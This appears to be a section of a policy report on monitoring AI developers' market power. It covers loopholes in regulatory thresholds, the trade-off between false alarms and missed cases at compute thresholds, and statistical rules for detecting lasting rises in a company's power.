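A company could avoid a threshold by splitting itself up. An app with 80 million EU users could become two apps with 40 million each, both under the 45 million threshold. Splitting a firm in two would also lower a market's concentration index, even if the same person owned both halves. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to divide services to avoid its thresholds. Researchers can guard against this in their own measurements by grouping companies according to who controls them.

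A rule based on chip ownership would miss developers that rent chips, such as Anthropic, but a rule based on a register that lists both the owner and the user of each large block of chips would cover them.

A developer could also keep its best model internal. The AI Act's definition, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat internal use as a market release if it is essential to a product sold to others or affects people's rights. A model that only helped staff design its successor might meet neither condition. A regulator could close this gap by requiring developers to give notice when a model finishes training, whether or not they plan to sell it.

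A developer's power is harder to judge when its users move to a partner's product. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million EU users, and 20 million of them switch to a phone maker's assistant that runs on the same model. The developer now reports 40 million users and falls below the threshold, although its model still serves all 60 million. But the developer has given up some power, because the phone maker can replace the model. A monitor should count everyone the model serves, including through partners' products, and separately record who could switch them to another model.

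*Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a highly capable model without crossing the training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or using more compute each time the model answers. None of the laws it reviews imposes duties based on inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. Total compute is harder to disguise because these methods mostly move work from training to inference.

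### False alarms and missed ones

Any threshold low enough to catch every powerful company will also catch some that aren't powerful. Epoch AI's list of models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ operations ends around mid-2025 and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them, from 12 developers. Suppose a regulator wants to use these estimates to find the five developers with the most compute, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

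| Threshold | Developers flagged | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The false alarms at 10²⁵ include the Saudi oil company Aramco, the French developer Mistral, and Nvidia. "False" here means only that a company is not among the five. Nvidia has great power but doesn't get it from training models. At 10²⁶ the regulator would miss OpenAI, Google and Meta.

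A threshold of 10²⁵ leads to seven unnecessary investigations, while a threshold of 10²⁶ misses three developers. The lower threshold is therefore better if missing a developer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation. It probably does, at least when an investigation starts with only a request for information.

A threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives a perfect result, but only because it was chosen after seeing the data. Google exceeds it with only one model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could mean that the model's true figure is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold would then miss Google. Because compute is growing fivefold a year, the threshold would also have to rise to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later to work as well.

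A regulator can reduce the harm from both errors by using two thresholds. A company that crossed the lower threshold would only have to report more data, while a company that crossed the higher one would face a full investigation.

### Telling a lasting rise from noise

A single quarter's change is often weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of its data suggest that this growth is slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

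A monitor may have to wait several quarters before a change in compute share is large enough to distinguish from estimation error. For example, the share of the world's AI compute held by five large American technology companies rose by 8 percentage points in the seven quarters to the end of 2025, or about 1.1 points a quarter. If each estimate has a typical random error of 2 points, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 2.8 points (2 × √2). A common rule is to take a change seriously once it is twice its typical error, which here is 5.7 points. At the average rate, the share would take five quarters to rise that much. If better disclosure cut the error in each estimate to 1 point, the rise would be detectable in three quarters.

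Estimates of change are often more trustworthy than estimates of level, because steady errors affect them less. If a researcher always overestimates Google's chip count by the same proportion, the level will be wrong but the trend may be about right. This holds only if the researcher recalculates past figures whenever the method changes.

Another safeguard is to act only when several measures rise together. Suppose a public body tracks ten companies on six measures every quarter, and each reading has an independent 5% chance of giving a false alarm. It should expect 12 false alarms a year from its 240 readings. If it acts only when at least three of a company's six measures give an alarm in the same quarter, it should expect to act on false alarms about once every 11 years.

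This rule can also miss fewer real cases. If each measure has a 60% chance of detecting a real rise in a given quarter, at least three of the six will detect it 82% of the time. These calculations assume that the measures' errors are independent, which is never quite true. Revenue and spending commitments often come from the same filing, and a new chip can raise several compute measures at once. The measures should therefore come from different sources and cover dependence or results as well as resources.

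Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to tracking AI progress. They argue that annual assessments would be too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s, and that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. They also recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Setting the trigger in advance makes it harder to explain away once a powerful company has reached it.

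A review of a lasting rise in one company's power could reasonably begin when at least three measures from separate sources have risen by more than their error over four quarters, and at least one of them measures something other than resources. A sudden jump, such as from a merger or an exclusive contract, should prompt an immediate review.

Even this rule would be hard to apply in December 2026 to Anthropic, the developer with the most public data. Its revenue passes easily, since it took in 3.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimates of its compute use stop at the end of 2025, Vercel's figures on customers' spending cover less than a year, and nobody regularly publishes a measure of how much its customers would lose without it.
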